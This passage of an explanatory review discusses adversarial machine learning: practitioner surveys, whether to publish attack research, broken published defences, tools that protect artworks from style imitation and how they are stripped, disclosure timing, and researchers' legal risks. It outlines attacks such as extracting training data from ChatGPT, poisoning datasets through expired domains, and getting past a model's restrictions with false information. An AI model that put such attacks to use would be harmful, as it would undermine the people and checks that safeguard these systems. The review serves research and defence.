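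Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, report a similar result from a newer survey, in which concern was related to a background in security but not to one in machine learning. But they surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. They ran six statistical tests on the answers, and neither of the two results for a security background would remain significant after the usual correction for that many tests. The survey is too small to show whether opinion has changed since 2020.

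For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. None of the ten priorities rated most important mentions adversarial examples. Better sharing of information about incidents came second, and preventing the theft of AI models also featured prominently. Some of the broader priorities, such as security audits, could include robustness tests. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. The exercise also concentrated on the most advanced AI systems, so it doesn't show how a bank, for example, sees the risks to its fraud detector.

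Some companies have good reasons not to worry about evasion. Participants in the 2022 survey who dismissed it most often said that attackers couldn't reach the necessary data, that the attack didn't apply to their product, or that nobody would have a motive. The first reason is plausible, since almost half the participants in the 2023 survey said that outsiders couldn't query their model.

Others may be unconcerned because someone else would bear the loss. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a company that sells a malware detector. If an attacker gets ransomware past the detector and a customer pays the ransom, the customer loses the money, while a contract or insurance usually protects the seller. The seller might also earn a fee for helping with the recovery. Its decision not to pay for a better defence may therefore make commercial sense even if its customers are not safe.

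Practitioners may also not know whether they would notice an attack. Grosse and colleagues asked about this in 2023, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use. They also found no relationship between how much participants knew about AI security and how much access their systems gave outsiders.

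## Costs and benefits of publishing attack research

A paper that describes an attack can help both attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compare the two effects by asking what each group could have done without the paper. Attackers gain most if they can turn the published method into a working attack but would not have found it themselves. Defenders gain little if they already knew about the weakness, if no good fix exists, or if the fix is too expensive to install everywhere.

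Publishing ordinary software flaws usually makes sense. They are fairly easy to find, so attackers may already know about them, and a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast these flaws with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with a key to one room could work out the key to the whole building, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe caution AI researchers against assuming that the case for disclosing software flaws also applies to AI.

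Nobody has a patch for adversarial examples. Even the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies about 26% of attacked images. The basic attacks are also easy to derive, since they need little more than the gradients that researchers already use in training. Publishing another one therefore does little to help attackers, who could work it out themselves, or defenders, who would still have little they could install. Publication is most clearly worthwhile when the attack shows that a proposed defence fails, because people might otherwise rely on it.

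### Testing defences in public

Peer review doesn't reliably catch bad defences. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, accepted a paper that claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who could change every pixel by half the range from black to white. That attacker can turn every image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than about 10%. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than on clean images (83%). In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) reports that the accuracy fell to zero after he changed one line of the evaluation code.

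The defence's developers replied with a new version that included a component missing from the paper. Changing one line broke that version too, and the same happened with the next. Before going public, Carlini had emailed the developers six times in six weeks and asked the conference's organisers for help.

Carlini has broken more than 30 published defences, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether attack papers are worthwhile. But the grey-image argument doesn't depend on his word, and the makers of broken defences usually accept the results. The makers of every defence evaluated in *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) were contacted before the paper was submitted. All but one acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

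Attacks on products can also reveal faults that ordinary accuracy tests miss. For example, a test on ordinary malware wouldn't have exposed CylancePROTECT's bias towards files containing text from a video game. The company also seems to have responded quickly. Skylight Cyber's post was dated 18 July 2019 (cited in Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*), and CERT/CC listed versions from before 21 July as vulnerable. These dates don't show that the company removed the general weakness to added text.

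Keeping an attack secret protects users only until someone else finds it. *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024) describes a way to steal part of a language model through the interface that OpenAI offers its customers. OpenAI changed the interface before Carlini published the attack. A week after he did, someone else published the same attack, which they had found independently. This is evidence that an attacker could have found the method, although Shevlane and Dafoe would give the second publication little weight. They think researchers should ask what rule the whole field should follow, not whether a colleague will publish anyway.

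### What attackers gain

Publishing working code helps attackers more than publishing only the idea, because running a program takes much less skill than writing one. The code mostly helps attackers of intermediate skill, since a phisher who succeeds by blurring a logo doesn't need it and an expert could write it anyway. AI agents make withholding code less effective, because they let less skilled people turn a written description into a working program. They also make it easier to devise an attack without any paper. The agents that Carlini and colleagues tested broke some real defences without a finished attack to copy.

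A published attack can transfer to commercial products whose parameters are secret. A product's owner may be slow to respond, because retraining a large model is expensive and might not remove the weakness. But transfer is uneven. In Han and colleagues' tests on web agents, the altered pictures usually failed on models from other families.

Attack papers may also draw attention away from more likely threats. The published success rates of attacks on traffic signs were far higher than the rate on production cars, so a carmaker that relied on them might spend too much on defending against stickers and too little on something more dangerous. This is a good reason to test attacks under realistic conditions, but not to keep them secret.

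These are reasons to expect harm, but neither the phishing logs nor the surveys of practitioners contain an identified case of a criminal reusing a published attack. They can't rule out such reuse either. The claim that publication causes harm therefore rests mostly on argument, while the value of publication for testing defences is well documented.

### Rewards for attack and defence

In a May 2026 position paper, *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang argues that the field rewards finding weaknesses more than fixing them. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 for papers published at security venues and 1.12 to 1 for those at AI venues. Across 15 other surveys for which Zhang could calculate a ratio, the average was 2.15 to 1.

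Zhang's explanation is plausible. An attack paper only has to show that one system fails under some conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Each new product also gives researchers a new target. Companies often keep their defences private, so the published record may understate the amount of defensive work.

The counts are weaker evidence because they depend heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 of the attack papers and only 5 of the defence papers, and excluding it lowers the ratio to 1.10. Excluding instead a review of certified robustness, which cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, raises the ratio to 1.92.

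Zhang considers the objection that researchers must understand threats before they can defend against them, and replies that researchers have already spent years mapping adversarial examples. Another objection is that the field has enough defences but struggles to get them into products. Zhang partly accepts this and wants more support for deployment and maintenance as well as research, but doesn't propose specific incentives.

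Too few people check published defences against adversarial examples. A shortage of defence papers is probably not the main problem, since so many published defences have failed. Carlini says he has co-authored more attacks on these defences than everyone else combined. He has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks one from a top security conference before he does.

Reviewers may also discourage honest work on defences. Carlini complains in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that reviewers reject papers without amazing results under every threat model, even though almost any paper that claims such results is wrong. Conferences could help by accepting modest improvements and rewarding researchers who test other people's defences.

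### When the attacker is not the wrongdoer

Zhang counts tools for avoiding face recognition as attacks. This is standard terminology, but it can suggest that whoever runs the system is in the right. Albert, Penney and colleagues point out in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that the "attacker" may be a protester hiding from an authoritarian government. A face-recognition system can't tell whether someone wearing a mask is a protester or a bank robber.

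Other attacks can serve the public. Someone might use one to find out whether a company trained its face-recognition model on their photograph, which could help them bring a court case. A researcher might extract a credit-scoring model to check whether it discriminates by race or gender. Defences against these attacks also prevent such investigations.

Albert and colleagues describe how an arms race could make surveillance worse. In their scenario, protesters cover their faces, so the state adopts software that can recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to adversarial clothing and then to patterned spectacles, and the state eventually identifies them by their eyes or the way they walk. The researchers admit this may seem far-fetched but cite existing techniques for most of the steps.

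Debates about publishing attacks tend to overlook that publishing a defence can also do harm, for instance by helping to strengthen systems that governments use against protesters. Albert and colleagues want vendors to refuse to do this work for such governments, and to design products that log or block abuse. They concede that voluntary measures have had limited success against abuses of commercial spyware. Researchers can't choose who benefits from a published attack either, since a robber can wear the same spectacles that a protester uses to avoid being recognised.

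### Protecting pictures with perturbations

Some artists add adversarial perturbations to their own work because they worry that someone will train an image generator on a few of their pictures to imitate their style. Two tools, Glaze and Mist, slightly alter a picture before the artist posts it. This makes the generator's encoder, which converts pictures into an internal code, represent the picture as if it were in a different style. A third tool, Anti-DreamBooth, interferes with the part of the generator that removes noise.

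Here the artist takes the attacker's usual role, making a perturbation that the forger tries to resist. But unlike an ordinary attacker, who can study a defence first, the artist has to choose the perturbation in advance, and the forger can then download the picture and wait for better tools.

The paper that introduced Glaze, *Glaze* (2023), claimed that a forger couldn't defeat it by transforming the altered pictures. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested all three tools on work by five historical and five contemporary artists:

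1. Alter 18 of the artist's pictures with one of the tools.
2. Try to remove the protection, then train a generator on the results.
3. Generate pictures for 10 different prompts.
4. Ask five people to compare each one with a picture from a generator trained on the artist's unaltered work.

People would prefer the forger's picture about 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked very well.

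The most successful removal method added random noise to the picture and then ran it through a public upscaling model trained to clean up noisy images. People then preferred the forger's pictures 42.2% of the time for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. Glaze often failed even when the researchers didn't try to remove it. When they used a standard training script instead of the one Glaze's developers had used, the figure was 30%, compared with at most 10% implied by the original tests.

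These results are below 50%, so the tools still had some effect on average. They protected some artists much more than others. The judges were online workers, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. Hönig and colleagues suggest that forgers may have bypassed the tools from the start, since the necessary software already existed, but this is conjecture.

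The Glaze team confirmed that the method removed much of version 1's protection and some of version 2's, but found that it often damaged faces, textures and high-contrast artwork. They released version 2.1 to resist the method, and argued that imperfect protection is still valuable, as with antivirus software and spam filters. The comparison only partly holds, because updating antivirus software protects a computer from then on, while a forger who has already downloaded a picture keeps a copy with the old protection. An update can still protect new pictures, and the protection may be enough against someone who doesn't try to remove it.

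Protective perturbations have done worse in later tests. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns from public examples what the perturbations look like. According to the University of Cambridge, the method recognised pictures altered with Nightshade, a related tool, with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection.

In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) defeated six image protection schemes, including some meant to prevent deepfakes or to watermark pictures, by giving protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with an instruction such as "Denoise this image". This worked better than the specialised attacks they compared it with. They also tried to design perturbations that would survive the editing model, but it still removed them easily. More capable models removed protection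 better, so pictures protected today will probably become easier to copy.

Hönig and colleagues note that Evani Radiya-Dixit and others reached a similar conclusion in 2021 about altering photographs to avoid face recognition. Patterned spectacles have one advantage over altered photographs, because they may only need to fool the system in use that day. But if the police keep the footage, they can analyse it again with a better model.

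### Notice, delay and withheld details

Researchers can limit the harm from an attack by changing when they publish it or how much they reveal.

| Practice | Whom it protects | Cost to reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the maker, and publish after a fix | Users of a product that the maker can fix | Others may be unable to repeat the attack on the original product |
| Tell the maker, and publish without waiting for a fix | People who might otherwise rely on a broken defence | None |
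| Publish the paper, but delay the code | Users, from attackers who can't write the code themselves | Others can't fully check the result until the code appears |
| Leave out important details | Users of a product that is hard to fix, and its maker's reputation | Others may never be able to check the result |

Carlini decides when to publish an attack mainly by asking whether a fix would protect people. When he and his colleagues found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, they gave OpenAI 90 days to fix the flaw. They also found that they could corrupt training data by buying expired web domains that public datasets still linked to and hosting different images on them. The datasets' owners added checks before the researchers published.

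The researchers who found a way to remove Glaze's protection sent its developers a draft but didn't wait for a fix before publishing, because a fix couldn't protect pictures already online. If artists were posting 1,000 newly protected pictures a day, a 90-day delay would leave another 90,000 pictures with protection that researchers knew how to remove. Publication at least let artists know about the weakness when deciding whether to keep posting.

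Sometimes it is better to keep a flaw private, even if nobody fixes it. As a student, Carlini found that he could change other students' enrolment at Berkeley if they visited a web page he controlled. The people who had built the system had left, and students couldn't stop using it. He kept quiet for four years because a public warning would have helped only attackers.

Advance notice also carries the risk that details of a flaw will leak before a fix is released. According to Willison (2026), a leak in October 2026 revealed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and exploits were circulating the night before the official fix came out. These were ordinary software flaws, but a flaw in a model could leak in the same way, and the risk grows with the number of people who need advance notice.

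Withholding code can mislead defenders as well as attackers. The Glaze team first tested the upscaling attack using their own version of it, and underestimated the attack. The code that Hönig and colleagues later shared produced better pictures. Secrecy about a defence causes similar problems. Hönig and colleagues couldn't get Glaze's code, so they had to test the released program without seeing how it worked.

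Wang and colleagues withheld the identities of the cars in their traffic-sign tests. This makes it harder to target the one car that missed altered stop signs, but it also means that its owners don't know about the problem and other researchers can't check whether the manufacturer has fixed it.

### Legal risks to researchers

Testing a product without its owner's permission may break the law. In the United States, the main legal risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. It prohibits obtaining information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands. Violations can lead to criminal charges or a lawsuit.

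Kumar and colleagues considered a researcher who pays for an image-recognition service, sends it altered pictures and records the answers. They thought this was unlikely to break the law, because the researcher bypasses no technical barrier, follows the terms of service and damages nothing. They saw more legal risk in copying the model through repeated queries, since terms of service often forbid reverse engineering. That risk is relevant to black-box attacks that rely on a substitute model.

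Whether violating the terms of service could break the law depended on where the case was heard. Four federal appeals courts interpreted "exceeding" authorisation broadly enough to include it, and three did not. Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2020, before the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States*, which concerned this question, so the split they describe may not reflect current law. They expected the court to choose the narrower interpretation and thought this would improve security in the long run.

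Researchers who test models can face legal risk under anti-fraud law as well as hacking law. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses tests in which researchers give a model false information, for example to get past its restrictions on harmful output. Legal protection would make results easier to reproduce, because other researchers could repeat the tests without risking a lawsuit. The protection would need limits, since a criminal looking for a weakness may send the same queries as a researcher.
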